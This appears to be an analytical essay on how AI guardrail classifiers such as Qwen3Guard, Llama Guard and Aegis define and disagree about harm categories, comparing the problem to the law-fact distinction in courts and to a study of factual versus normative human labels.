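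The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes another Alibaba guardrail, designed to preserve disagreement about what is harmful. The model labels items as safe, unsafe or controversial, using "controversial" for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or be judged differently across applications. Operators can choose a strict mode that treats controversial items as unsafe or a loose mode that treats them as safe.

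Since they had few controversial examples, the developers made more by a procedure with several steps:

1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On each half, they trained two models with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model flagged more than the other.
3. They used each pair of models to label the other half of the data.
4. They labeled an item controversial when the predictions for it conflicted.

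The procedure relies on an earlier finding that doubling the share of safe examples made a model reclassify some borderline items from unsafe to safe. The report contradicts itself on which mixture produced the stricter models. The proportions of the training data can therefore move the boundary much as a threshold does, but operators can't see or change them. The finding also suggests a limit to the controversial label, which marks items that two versions of a similar model classify differently. The procedure wouldn't find disagreement among people about an item that both versions flag, even though they may disagree bitterly, as they might about instructions for an abortion in a country that bans it.

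### How definitions differ between vendors

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compiles the definitions of 174 categories from 17 taxonomies, classifiers, benchmarks and usage policies. In its list, Meta's Llama Guard has a category for responses containing "specialized financial, medical, or legal advice", without YuFeng-XGuard's condition about qualifications. Qwen3Guard and NVIDIA's Aegis have no category for medical advice, although Aegis covers content that encourages or assists the use of regulated or controlled substances.

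Suppose a hospital's chatbot, using text that a pharmacist has approved, tells a patient to increase lisinopril to 20 mg. Llama Guard's definition covers this response. YuFeng-XGuard's arguably does not, because a qualified person approved the advice. Qwen3Guard has no obvious category for it, and Aegis covers it only if a prescription drug counts as a regulated substance. Vendors could describe all four guardrails as detecting risk, even though they cover different risks.

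The crime categories also differ. Llama Guard's cover responses that enable, encourage or endorse a crime, whereas the Aegis category also includes confessions. A man's statement that he shoplifted as a teenager and regrets it falls under the Aegis definition but apparently not under Llama Guard's. Qwen3Guard goes beyond crime with a category for "Unethical Acts", which includes behaviors that "while not illegal are still considered unethical", without specifying who considers them so. Llama Guard has no general category for immorality.

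Vendors also differ on politics. Llama Guard has a category for factual errors about electoral systems. Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category covers only demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures that someone deliberately creates or spreads and that could deceive the public. An operator who read just the category's name might think it banned political subjects altogether.

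Aegis also has a middle label, "Needs Caution", for content that its classifier doesn't rate as unsafe. It resembles Qwen3Guard's controversial label, but it marks a lower level of concern, while Qwen3Guard's marks content that applications may treat differently. An item could deserve caution under every policy, or be perfectly acceptable under one policy and intolerable under another.

What a taxonomy leaves out can also be a policy choice. Egal and Taskin imagine a child who asks a chatbot for help with homework and mentions that her arm hurts because her mother's boyfriend gets angry when she makes mistakes. Of the 144 categories whose definitions were clear enough to classify, 104 concern what a model produces, 25 concern the user's intentions, and 15 concern the user's condition or the effects on the user. None covers harm that another person inflicts on the user. Egal and Taskin attribute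 this gap to the taxonomies' purpose, which is to classify what a model "might be blamed for saying". Every classifier they examined produces a flag meant to trigger blocking, filtering or refusal, and blocking this child's message would make things worse.

The omission shows that how vendors plan to use a flag influences what they look for. But it doesn't show that every category must contain a prohibition. A vendor could add a category for children who report abuse, and an operator could use it to offer help without forbidding anything.

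### How far moderation systems disagree

Definitions of harm could differ without changing many verdicts. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, tested this for hate speech by running seven systems on the same set of more than 1.3 million artificial sentences. The systems were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective, and four general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. Most sentences combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and a hateful phrase, often followed by a call for hostility or violence. The rest were positive or neutral.

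Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. This gap means little by itself, because the vendors' scores don't share a scale and an operator could set a different threshold for each. But thresholds can't fix a difference in ranking. Mistral's service scored positive sentences about members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, higher than its average for hateful sentences. OpenAI's service scored the same sentences at 0.03. Fasching and Lelkes infer that Mistral's service relies heavily on which group a sentence mentions, and OpenAI's on what the sentence says about the group.

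The systems also scored slurs in friendly sentences differently. An example is a sentence saying that all members of a group are great people, with a slur in place of the group's name. When the slurs were racial, particularly against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.018 and 0.142. Both systems could have detected the slur and the praise. Whether the praise makes the slur acceptable is a policy question, and each system has a different answer built in.

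A service can use the same threshold for every group and still treat groups differently. Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the results that OpenAI's service flagged anything scoring above about 0.40, whatever the group. But it gave hateful sentences about Christians an average score of 0.814, and the same sentences about "woke people" an average of 0.417, barely above the cut-off. They suggest that bias in such systems may have moved "upstream", from the threshold to the score. The difference might not be bias, since many hate speech rules protect religion but not political outlook. Even so, an operator that wanted to protect both groups equally couldn't do it with one threshold.

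These results have limits. The researchers gave the four language models no definition of hate speech, to see the models' defaults, and a written policy might have brought the verdicts closer together. The models are also old by now, and the test sentences were artificial, so they lacked the context of real posts.

More recent work also suggests that harm categories contain policy. *xList-Hate* (2026) reviews studies in which language models often disagreed markedly about the same content, and concludes that such systems do not implement "a single, stable notion of hate speech". *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* finds that language models' moderation of their own answers varies most by user location when the content is political. This fits the analysis of Social Disruption as a category that depends on local law.

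The test sets used to compare guardrails also differ in what they count as harmful. On prompts from the Aegis test set, the largest Qwen3Guard model has an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On OpenAI's test set, loose mode does better, with 81.3 against 68.8. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* takes the better mode for each of seven English prompt tests and reports an average of 90.0, the highest in its comparison. Using either mode throughout would give an average of about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, which has no choice of modes. Qwen3Guard therefore comes first only when its mode, and so its policy, is chosen separately for each test.

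In the same results, both modes score at least 97.4 on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, which consist of plainly dangerous requests. This supports Cohen's view that particular cases of harm can be uncontroversial even when no general type of harm is. A guardrail's built-in policy has little effect on how it classifies a request for help with a bombing, but a much larger effect on how it classifies borderline insults, protests and jokes.

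### Replacing thick categories with plain attributes

A defender of separation can accept all this and give up harm categories. The guardrail would record plain attributes, such as "names a drug" or "tells the reader to change a dose", and the operator's policy would specify which combinations to forbid. *xList-Hate* takes a step in this direction by proposing a checklist for detecting hate speech. An attribute counts as plain only if people who disagree about what to forbid can still agree on whether it is present. Experiments on labelers are needed to find out whether they agree in practice, but we can ask which categories would remain if they did.

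YuFeng-XGuard's Physical Security category, which covers information such as how to pick locks or disable surveillance equipment, can be defined almost entirely without value judgments. A locksmith and a worried landlord can agree that a text explains how to open a lock without a key. The same is true of much of Microsoft's sexual category, which Egal and Taskin record as language about anatomy, romantic relationships and sexual acts. But a definition without value judgments can be very broad. This one includes wedding speeches and biology lessons, so the operator still has to decide which parts to forbid.

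Other categories can still be separated from policy if someone supplies facts from outside the text. A guardrail can record that a post calls people to a square at eight o'clock, and the operator can check whether the gathering needs a permit. It can record that a text advises a change of dose, and the operator can check the writer's qualifications. Llama Guard's definition of defamation requires a statement to be verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation, so the guardrail could record what the text claims about whom, and a fact-checker could judge whether the claim meets that definition. In each case, the law or the outside fact is a separate input that the operator can replace.

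A vendor might keep "illegal" as an attribute and specify the country. Even a critic of French law can accept the description "illegal under French law." The guardrail would then describe the item accurately, but in relation to France's policy, and an operator in Brazil would need a different description.

Detecting hate speech can be partly separated from deciding what to forbid. A checklist could record whether a sentence contains a slur, which group it mentions, whether it praises or attacks the group, and whether it calls for action. OpenAI's and Mistral's services could give the same answers for a friendly sentence about the Ku Klux Klan, and the operator could then decide whether to allow it. The disagreement would remain, but people could see it in a written policy. However, Llama Guard's definition covers responses that "demean or dehumanize" people, and a short list of attributes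 seems unlikely to capture everything that demeans someone.

Perspective's main category, toxicity, is harder still, because its definition includes comments that are "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable". Philippa Foot thought that plain description could settle whether an act is rude. In her view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone who accepts that an act causes offense by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If she was right, a guardrail could identify rudeness by recording the offense and the lack of respect. But communities differ over what respect requires, so a lack of respect is hardly easier to identify neutrally than rudeness.

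Social Ethics and Qwen3Guard's "Unethical Acts" can't be defined without value judgments. Without such a judgment, "extreme selfishness" becomes advice to put oneself first, which would include most guides to negotiating a salary. Recording who gains, who loses and how much would help when a text gives those details, but someone would still have to decide how much self-interest is too much. A vendor that wanted only plain attributes would have to drop both categories, leaving any operator that wanted to screen for selfishness to write its own definition.

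## The case from the courts that the line settles who decides

For centuries, courts have had to separate finding facts from applying law, because they often give the two jobs to different people. Nunn (2021), in *Law, Fact, and Procedural Justice*, quotes an old Latin maxim that judges do not decide questions of fact and juries do not decide questions of law. In a trial over a car crash, the jury decides whether the light was red, and the judge decides what the law requires of a driver at a red light.

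The line also determines how closely an appeal court reviews a decision. Appeal judges decide questions of law de novo, as if nobody had decided them before, but they overturn findings of fact only for a clear mistake. Warner (2005), in *All Mixed Up About Mixed Questions*, calls the choice between these two kinds of review the most important single factor in whether an appeal succeeds.

Randall Warner, then an appellate lawyer and now a trial judge in Arizona, gives mostly practical reasons for the arrangement. Jurors see the witnesses, while appeal judges usually have only a written record. Appeal judges know more law than jurors and have more time to think than trial judges, but there are too few of them to rehear every trial. Warner also gives a reason unrelated to accuracy, which is that people are traditionally entitled to have their peers judge their conduct. He thinks we would therefore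 still ask juries whether someone took due care even if we had a perfect lie detector.

### Three parts of a case

A court has to establish what happened, what the law says, and whether the facts meet the legal test. The last of these is called a mixed question of law and fact. Newman (2026), in *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, traces its usual definition to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982). Under that definition, the facts are established, the rule is undisputed, and the question is whether the rule, applied to those facts, "is or is not violated".

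In *Pullman-Standard*, Black workers at a railway car maker said its seniority system discriminated against them, and an appeal court decided for itself that the system had a discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held that intent to discriminate was a question of fact, so the appeal court should have accepted the trial judge's finding unless it was clearly wrong.

Some mixed questions are easy, such as whether a driver doing 60 broke a limit of 55. But if the law requires reasonable care, two people can agree on the weather, the speed and every movement of both cars, and still disagree about whether the driver was careful.

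In a guardrail, the description of an item corresponds to what happened, the policy to the law, and the verdict to the answer to the mixed question. The separation claim therefore requires that someone could answer the mixed question using only a description written without knowledge of the law.

Before he became a judge, Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a court could in principle give the jury a separate instruction for every state of facts it might find. Together, those instructions would be the function g from the strong form of the separation claim, and the jury could find the facts and look up the verdict. Francis Bohlen, a professor of tort law, objected in 1924 that nobody can write all the instructions in advance because circumstances combine in innumerable ways. He concluded that judges can only announce broad principles and leave the jury to work out what those principles require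 in each case.

This objection doesn't defeat the strong form, because a verdict could follow from a description even if nobody had written the instruction beforehand. Courts have a procedure like this, the special verdict, in which the jury answers specific questions of fact and the judge applies the law to the answers. Newman says that courts use it relatively rarely and that it is easy only when a case has few factual disputes.

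*All Mixed Up About Statutes* (Warner, 2022) illustrates the difficulty with a law that covers people who "regularly" collect debts. If the jury only reported facts and the judge decided whether they amounted to "regularly", the jury would have to report how many letters the defendant sent in a year, how many calls it made, how many of its employees spent more than a quarter of their time on collection, and everything else the word might depend on. It is much easier to explain "regularly" to the jury and ask whether the defendant regularly collects debts. A guardrail that described items for a policy it hadn't seen would need an even longer list, since it wouldn't know that the policy was about debt collection.

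### Is there a real difference between law and fact?

The difference between questions of fact and questions of law seems obvious at the extremes. In Nunn's example, whether Clarence Earl Gideon had robbed a pool room in 1961 was a question of fact, and whether the Constitution entitled him to a lawyer was a question of law. Scholars disagree about whether any general principle explains both answers and also covers the cases in between.

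In the 1890s James Bradley Thayer, an American scholar of evidence, gave an influential early account of the distinction between law and fact. He defined fact as whatever exists or happens, and law as the rules that courts enforce. But he denied that this distinction explained who decided which questions. He argued that judges had always decided many questions of fact, and had often disguised this by calling them questions of law.

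Jon Newman, a federal judge for more than half a century, thinks law and fact stay distinct even in a mixed question. A court can still find the facts, identify the law and then apply the law to the facts. Newman considers the last step legal work, however many facts it involves, because applying a broad standard gives the standard a more specific meaning.

Pardo and Allen (2017, first published in 2003) argue in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* that "law" and "fact" are labels that allocate authority to decide, for practical reasons. They reject the distinction altogether, denying that it is ontological (that law and fact are different kinds of thing), epistemological (that we come to know them in different ways) or analytical (that the concepts themselves separate them). According to Warner, one of their arguments is that a legal question is about what the law is, which is itself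 a question of fact. The relationship between judge and jury, the conventional meanings of the two words, and whether an issue is of general importance or specific to one situation all influence the labels.

The strongest evidence for this view is that courts label the same issue differently in different settings. Nunn describes the case of Ronald Barbour, who drove to Washington in 1994 to assassinate the President. Secret Service agents got him to confess by promising mental health treatment, and the next day, in a psychiatric facility, he agreed to let them search his apartment and car. The appeal court called the voluntariness of consent to a search a question of fact and, two sentences later, the voluntariness of a confession a question of law, without explaining the difference. The Supreme Court treats reasonableness as a question of fact when one person injures another, but as a question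 of law when the police act.

One reply to Pardo and Allen is that judges use the words "law" and "fact" consistently, even though no general theory separates the two. A question is one of fact if it has survived the court's initial screening and calls for an inductive inference from evidence about the events in dispute. Every other question is one of law. This account fits most of what juries do, and it would also make some of a guardrail's work factual, such as inferring from a message's wording that a child wrote it. It fits Barbour's case less well, since deciding whether he confessed voluntarily seems to need the same kind of inference as deciding whether he voluntarily agreed to the search.

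Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, gives a more cynical account. He argued that law and fact are so hard to separate that courts can use whichever label suits their wish to intervene or stay out. Smith (2009), in *The Analytic Distinction between Questions of Fact and Questions of Law*, objects that Craig simply assumes that no deeper reason explains when courts want to intervene. A related proposal is that a court should intervene only when it is better placed than the original decision maker. Smith replies that a court is better at interpreting only when the question is one of law. If so, this practical account relies on the distinction it was supposed to replace. But a decision maker can be better placed for other reasons, such as having watched the witnesses, so Smith's argument doesn't show that every practical account is circular.

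Smith also sees a problem with trying to find all the facts before consulting the law. Christopher Enright proposed that each element of a law is a generalization of the facts it covers, as "land" in the law of trespass covers a meadow. Smith replies that the world contains a potentially infinite number of facts, and that we need legal concepts to pick out the relevant ones. In a trespass case, for example, a court will record where the boundary runs and ignore the color of the grass.

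The description of the lisinopril post served them so well because its author had read all three policies. However, even if we need the law to know which questions to ask, the answers don't have to depend on it. For example, a landowner and a hiker who disagree about the right to roam can still agree on where the fence is.

### Can the rule be refined for other cases?

Warner offers a test for deciding who should apply a law to the facts. If a court can explain or refine the law in a way that would apply to other cases, it is interpreting the law, and the judge should decide. If the law is already as clear as anyone can reasonably make it, and the only remaining question is whether it covers these facts, the jury should decide, or the trial judge if there is no jury.

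Two of his examples are easy. An Ohio court had to decide whether a dog rescue was an "agricultural use" of land. We would expect the law to treat all dog rescues alike, so the court made a ruling about dog rescues in general. In a California case, the question was whether a victim with a swollen eye and two weeks of blurred vision had suffered "serious bodily injury". Injuries vary endlessly, from trivial to fatal, so a ruling on this one would be little help in deciding the next. The appeals court called the case close and deferred to the trial judge.

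Warner compares the first kind of law to a digital signal and the second to an analog one. A digital law has a limited number of possible cases, such as the kinds of institution where an inmate counts as a "prisoner". An analog law covers a nearly infinite range of cases, as one using the word "regularly" does. He treats these as the ends of a continuum and warns that many laws need both kinds of decision.

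A dispute between neighbors in Washington State shows how the two decisions can fit together. State law allowed courts to stop people from putting up structures out of spite, and one neighbor complained about groves of trees. The appeal court ruled that trees can be a "structure" when someone has arranged them artificially, which settled the point for future cases. It then deferred to the trial judge, who had found that the cypress grove was a spite structure and the poplar grove was not.

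The test has limits. Warner concedes that there is no formula for knowing when a law needs more refinement. A Colorado court ruled that a ramp leading to a crosswalk is not part of the crosswalk, but he thinks it could have left the question to the trial judge in each case. Another Colorado court let a jury decide whether a BB gun was a deadly weapon, but it could have ruled that BB guns always are or never are. Warner also allows exceptions for policy reasons. Whether the police had probable cause for a search depends on the facts of each case as much as whether a driver was careful, but appeal courts decide it afresh so that constitutional rights mean the same thing everywhere.

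These concessions bring Warner closer to Pardo and Allen, though he insists that there are real differences between kinds of legal issue. Where a court could reasonably either refine the rule or leave it alone, the kind of issue doesn't settle who decides, so the court has to choose.

### Three Supreme Court decisions

In *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018), a bankrupt company needed the consent of a creditor who was not an "insider", someone too close to the company for their consent to count. The creditor, a retired surgeon, had paid $5,000 for a claim worth $2.76 million on paper and was in a romantic relationship with one of the company's officers. The bankruptcy judge found that he had bought the claim as a stranger would, so he was not an insider. The Supreme Court held that appeal courts should defer to that conclusion. It said that how closely they review a mixed question of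 law and fact depends on whether answering it takes mainly legal or mainly factual work, and that this one was "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets".

Warner had criticized this approach in 2005, when lower courts were already using it. Suppose someone trips on a sidewalk. If the owner denies that there was a crack, the case looks factual, and the appeal court defers. If the owner admits the crack but denies any duty to warn about it, the same issue of negligence looks legal, and the appeal court decides afresh. Warner thought an issue should get the same kind of review in every case. Newman suggests that the kind of review depends, at least in some cases, on how much courts want a clear rule. They want one for police searches, because officers need guidance, but don't think it important or practical to write one for every way of being careless.

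In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), a man argued that his deportation would cause extreme hardship to his son, a U.S. citizen. An immigration judge decided that the hardship was not severe enough. The appeals court could review that decision only if the case raised a question of law, and it dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that applying the hardship standard to established facts is a mixed question of law and fact, and therefore a question of law, even when it requires close attention to the facts. It added that review of such a question might still be deferential.

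Two years later, in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far deference goes when nobody disputes the facts. Douglas Humberto Urias-Orellana had fled El Salvador with his wife and child. He testified that a hitman had shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the whole family, that men had threatened him after each of several moves, and that one of them had assaulted him. The immigration judge believed him but denied asylum, ruling that these events did not amount to "persecution". Under the appeals court's precedents, death threats counted only if they were menacing enough to cause "significant actual suffering or harm", and he had provided no medical or psychological evidence of that.

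On March 4, 2026, the justices unanimously held that appeal courts must defer to the immigration authorities on the whole determination, including whether agreed facts amount to "persecution". A court can overturn the decision only if any reasonable adjudicator would have to reach the opposite one. Two immigration judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions on the same facts, and an appeal court might have to uphold both.

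The justices based this on what Congress had enacted rather than on a theory of law and fact. The Court had deferred on the entire persecution decision in a 1992 case, and the justices held that Congress had since written that approach into the statute. Urias-Orellana hadn't challenged the definition of persecution, and the government agreed that courts should decide purely legal questions about that definition afresh.

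The syllabus, a summary that the Court's reporter of decisions prepares and that isn't part of the opinion, explains how this fits with *Wilkinson*. A question can count as one of law for deciding whether a court may hear it, without that settling how closely the court should review it. The same type of question, whether agreed facts meet a legal standard, was thus treated as law for one purpose and given the deference due to facts for another. This is much easier to explain if the labels settle who decides than if they describe the kind of question.

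But courts can't assign the labels arbitrarily. In all three cases, people could establish what had happened without agreeing on whether it met the legal test. The courts were arguing about who should decide that.

### Is a mousetrap a hunting tool?

The facts of the mousetrap request in *YuFeng-XGuard* are also undisputed. The user asked for marketing highlights for a mousetrap that can catch weasels, and the guardrail flagged the request under an online shop's list of banned goods, which includes weapons, tobacco products and "wildlife and hunting tools".

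The request is one plain sentence, so it's clear what happened, but the policy is less clear. "Wildlife and hunting tools" could mean wild animals and tools for hunting, or tools for dealing with wildlife and tools for hunting. The definition lists merchandise, but doesn't specify whether it forbids only selling the goods or also writing advertisements for them, or whether pest control counts as hunting.

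Then someone has to decide whether the request meets the policy. In its explanation, the model called the product "a trap designed to capture wildlife (weasels)". The user had described a mousetrap that could catch weasels, and did not say what it was designed for. The model's description turns a household product into a wildlife tool, which makes the verdict look like a simple match between the facts and the rule.

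By Warner's test, a decision interprets the policy if someone could refine the policy in a way that would also apply to other cases. The operator could easily do that here by adding "Traps for household pests are not hunting tools", or "Any trap that can catch a wild animal larger than a rat is a hunting tool". Either sentence would settle this request and probably many later ones for similar traps. Mousetraps are like dog rescues, since we would expect a shop to treat all mousetraps alike. By Warner's test, the model was therefore interpreting the policy, which should have been the operator's job.

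The operator might prefer a refinement that leaves some judgment to the guardrail, as the Washington court did with the trees. It could write that a household trap becomes a hunting tool when a seller markets it mainly for catching wild animals. The guardrail would then have to judge how much of the advertisement was about weasels. Sellers can vary their wording endlessly, so a decision about one advertisement would be little help in judging the next, and under Warner's test the guardrail would make that decision. The guardrail might reasonably flag the same request under this rule, so the original verdict was not necessarily wrong, but the model had filled a gap in the policy that the operator may not have known about.

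The confidence score doesn't reveal this gap. The model's score of 0.67 could reflect doubt about what the user wanted, about what "hunting tools" means, or about whether this trap counts as one. An operator should respond differently to each, getting more information when the doubt is about the facts and writing a better rule when it is about the meaning.

The threshold can't settle whether mousetraps are forbidden either. The published example gives no threshold, but the request would fail at 0.5 and pass at 0.7. Because the operator sets one threshold for the whole category, raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would also let through any request about weapons or tobacco that scored between those values.

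### Who applies the policy, and who can check

On the third view, which draws on the courts, we should ask who decides whether an item meets the policy and who can review that decision, which is more useful than looking for a natural boundary between perceiving harm and applying policy. The table compares a jury trial with the mousetrap case.

| Question | In a jury trial | In the mousetrap case |
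|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The jury decides | The guardrail reads the request |
| What does the rule mean? | The judge decides | The operator wrote the rule; the guardrail filled its gaps |
| Do the facts meet the rule? | Usually the jury decides | The guardrail decides |
| Who looks again? | An appeal court, closely on law and lightly on fact | Nobody, unless the operator arranges it |

An operator could use Warner's test to divide the work between reviewers and the guardrail. When a flagged item raises a question that will recur, a reviewer should decide it without regard to the guardrail's verdict and write the answer into the policy. When the question will probably never recur in the same form, such as whether one joke on a forum was disrespectful, the reviewer could leave the verdict alone unless it was clearly wrong. This would reserve reviewers' time for decisions that affect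 many items. Reviewers would also have to check some of the items that passed, because a guardrail that applies "hunting tools" too narrowly will pass items it should have flagged.

Courts have better reasons to defer to juries than operators have to defer to guardrails. Jurors see the witnesses testify and appeal judges usually don't, whereas a reviewer can read the same request that the guardrail classified. Jurors also represent a community whose standards the law is meant to apply, and a model trained on other models' labels doesn't. Efficiency is the reason that applies to both, since nobody could review every message on a large service. It justifies letting most verdicts stand, but it isn't evidence that they are right.

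On the third view, the problem with built-in categories is mainly that the operator can't tell who applied the policy they contain or ask them to reconsider. It matters less that a category contains a policy, since every usable category may contain one. For example, someone had to apply the definition of YuFeng-XGuard's Medicine category to label anonymous medical advice in the training data as unqualified or acceptable. The operator never sees those decisions and can't review them separately from the model's verdicts.

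However, the courts don't support the claim that the separation is only a choice about who decides. Judges have real freedom in how they label mixed questions, but nobody proposes that a jury should decide what the Constitution means, or that an appeal court should normally decide whether a light was red. Even Pardo and Allen say that the conventional meanings of "law" and "fact" influence the labels. Judges have the most choice when the question is whether established facts meet a test, and most disputes about guardrails, including the one over the mousetrap, are of this kind.

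### Where the comparison with courts fails

If a prosecutor at trial called a mousetrap a hunting tool, the seller's lawyer would point out that people buy mousetraps for their kitchens, and the judge would hear both readings before choosing one. Nobody argued for the user when the guardrail made its decision. The guardrail also has no way to get testimony or answers to questions, so it has to guess when the policy depends on something outside the text, such as whether weasels are protected where the seller lives.

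Courts also give reasons that can bind later cases. When the Ohio court ruled on dog rescues, it gave other owners and officials a decision to rely on. YuFeng-XGuard's explanation of the mousetrap verdict has no effect on the next request. The model could pass a slightly reworded version of the same request tomorrow without having to justify the different verdict. Creating something like a precedent requires changing the policy or retraining the model.

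In one respect, this makes refining a rule easier than it is in law. A court has to wait for a case and a legislature has to pass a bill, but an operator can add a sentence about mousetraps in a minute. So under Warner's test, more questions should go back to the operator than go to judges. The difficulty comes later, when the policy has hundreds of such sentences and the guardrail has to apply them all together.

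People who lose in court can usually appeal to judges who had no part in the decision. Users whose prompts are blocked by a guardrail can't appeal unless the service has built a way to do so, and they may never learn which rule was responsible. Even when a service offers an appeal, the operator that wrote the policy usually also decides whether the guardrail applied it correctly. In *Urias-Orellana*, by contrast, Congress set the degree of deference, and the immigration authorities could not change it themselves.

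Jurors usually hear the legal test before they deliberate, so they already know which facts will matter when they decide what happened. A guardrail with a custom policy also receives the rule before it evaluates the text. This similarity is a problem for the separation claim. If knowing the rule changes which facts people find, as some experiments on factual and normative judgment suggest, then giving the decisions to different people won't keep the description neutral unless the people who write it don't know the rule.

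## Do people find the same facts when a rule is at stake?

Balagopalan and colleagues tested more than 3,000 people to see whether those who had never seen a rule would report the same facts as those who knew it. When people only reported features, their answers implied more violations than other people found when judging the same items against the rule. If the two groups had reported the same facts, a vendor could collect descriptions once and apply each operator's policy to them.

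### Two questions about the same dog

The researchers invented four rules, each with three features. Any one feature was enough to break the rule.

| Setting | An item breaks the rule if it... | Extra violations when people only reported features |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing, for an office or school | shows a lot of skin; has text, graphics or images; includes short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
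| Meals, for a school | is high in sugar; has a lot of fried food; has less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Pets, for an apartment building | is a large dog; is not well groomed; appears aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments, for an online forum | is negative about race, religion or similar characteristics; is threatening; uses obscene language | Under 8 points |

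Each setting had 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people labeled each item in each condition. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. In the normative condition, people read the rule, such as a building's pet code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer.

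These features were about as plain as a vendor could want, though people could still disagree about what counts as a large dog. The researchers avoided anything that depended on intent or specialist knowledge, and they left "sexually provocative" out of the dress code.

The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points per item for clothing and comments, and about 20 for meals and pets. These averages ignore direction, so they include differences due to chance. With only 20 people in each group, an item that split people evenly would show an average gap of about 12.5 points even if the question made no difference. The figures in the table are better evidence because they keep the direction, so chance differences mostly cancel out. People in the descriptive condition also reported 11 of the 12 features more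 often.

The two conditions produced significantly different labels for 37.8% of individual meals but only 3.5% of individual comments. The test allows false positives on up to 5% of items, so chance could explain the figure for comments, although the average across all 2,000 comments did differ significantly. The gap was much larger on contentious items, which the researchers defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the descriptive labels. The share of these items with significantly different labels was highest for meals, at 63%. But of the four settings, comments are closest to what most guardrails check, and the effect there looks real but small.

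People who knew the rule also knew what the judgment was for, which might have changed what they counted as a short skirt. The researchers therefore ran a third condition, in which they told people the setting but not the rule and asked them to report features. For clothes, the setting was whether they "could be worn in an office or school setting". The gap remained with this added context, which made no significant difference on average for meals and pets. For comments, it raised the share of items with significantly different labels from about 4% to 10%.

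The researchers ran two smaller checks on part of the data. In the first, they varied whether people gave the verdict before or after the features, because earlier psychology experiments had found that people adjust their view of the facts to fit a verdict they are already forming. In the second, they asked about compliance instead of violation. Neither change made a significant difference.

These checks don't rule out a simpler explanation. People in the descriptive condition were asked about three features, and a single yes made the item a violation. If someone carelessly says yes to each absent feature 5% of the time, about 14% of harmless items become violations. This can't easily explain why people in the descriptive condition also reported individual features more often. However, people in the normative condition gave the features as reasons for a verdict, and someone who had just approved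 a dog had little reason to mark it as large. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the study collected and combined the answers.

Models trained on the two sets of labels also differed. The researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, and a text classifier, ALBERT, on each set, then tested them on new items against people's direct verdicts. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate than those trained on normative labels and wrongly flagged more items. Accuracy fell by about as much as it did from adding 20 to 40% label noise or discarding 50 to 95% of the training data. On comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with about 2% for switching to a larger model, though results in that setting varied a lot.

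All of this counts as error only if people's direct verdicts are the right answers. Balagopalan and colleagues assume they are, because they are interested in systems that reproduce human judgment. An operator that wanted its rule applied literally might prefer the stricter labels.

### Leniency or a different kind of judgment

Balagopalan and colleagues noticed that people judging whether an item broke a rule often decided close calls in the item's favor. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about a wrong accusation than a wrong description, since only the accusation could hurt someone. A person who is 60% sure that a skirt is short might answer yes to "Is it short?" but want to be 80% sure before saying that its wearer broke the dress code.

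If that is the whole explanation, a detector trained on "just the facts" is still useful, because its descriptions are sound and the operator can add the missing leniency by raising the threshold. The operator would need to know how far to raise it for each rule, since the gap for meals and pets was at least twice the gap for clothing and comments.

The pattern of gaps doesn't fit this explanation very well, though. If people were lenient because they feared hurting someone, they might be most lenient about people's comments and clothes, and least lenient about plates of food. The study found nearly the opposite. This is weak evidence, since the settings also differed in how many of their items were borderline.

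The other interpretation is that judging whether a rule was broken is a different task from finding facts, even when the rule mentions only facts. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, whose director was one of the researchers, calls the two kinds of reasoning "qualitatively different" in its article *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*. The study itself describes normative judgment as a holistic process that "cannot be neatly decomposed into factual prediction and rule application". Elsewhere the study is more cautious and calls it an open question whether people should establish the facts first.

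Better evidence for this view comes from cases where nobody disputes the facts. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked 115 people about rules whose wording and purpose sometimes conflicted. In one example, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a customer with a naughty pet monkey does the reverse. Both wording and purpose affected whether people said someone had broken the rule.

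Everybody agrees that a guide dog is a dog, so doubt about the facts can't explain any leniency toward its owner. Raising a dog detector's threshold wouldn't separate the guide dog from an unruly one, because the detector would be equally confident about both. It would also miss the monkey, a case that shows attention to a rule's purpose can make people stricter as well as more lenient. A vendor could add features such as "trained to assist" and "disturbs customers", but someone would have to know why the restaurant made the rule to think of them.

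For some policies, people seem to reach verdicts that follow from the facts. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), three people with security experience judged whether 200 requests to a computer system were authorized, and they agreed unanimously on 186. The researchers then wrote the policies as logical expressions over recorded facts, and two separately built programs reproduced all 198 verdicts that the expressions could settle. So facts can be enough to decide precise permissions, although, as with the lisinopril post, the people who chose which facts to record had already seen the policies.

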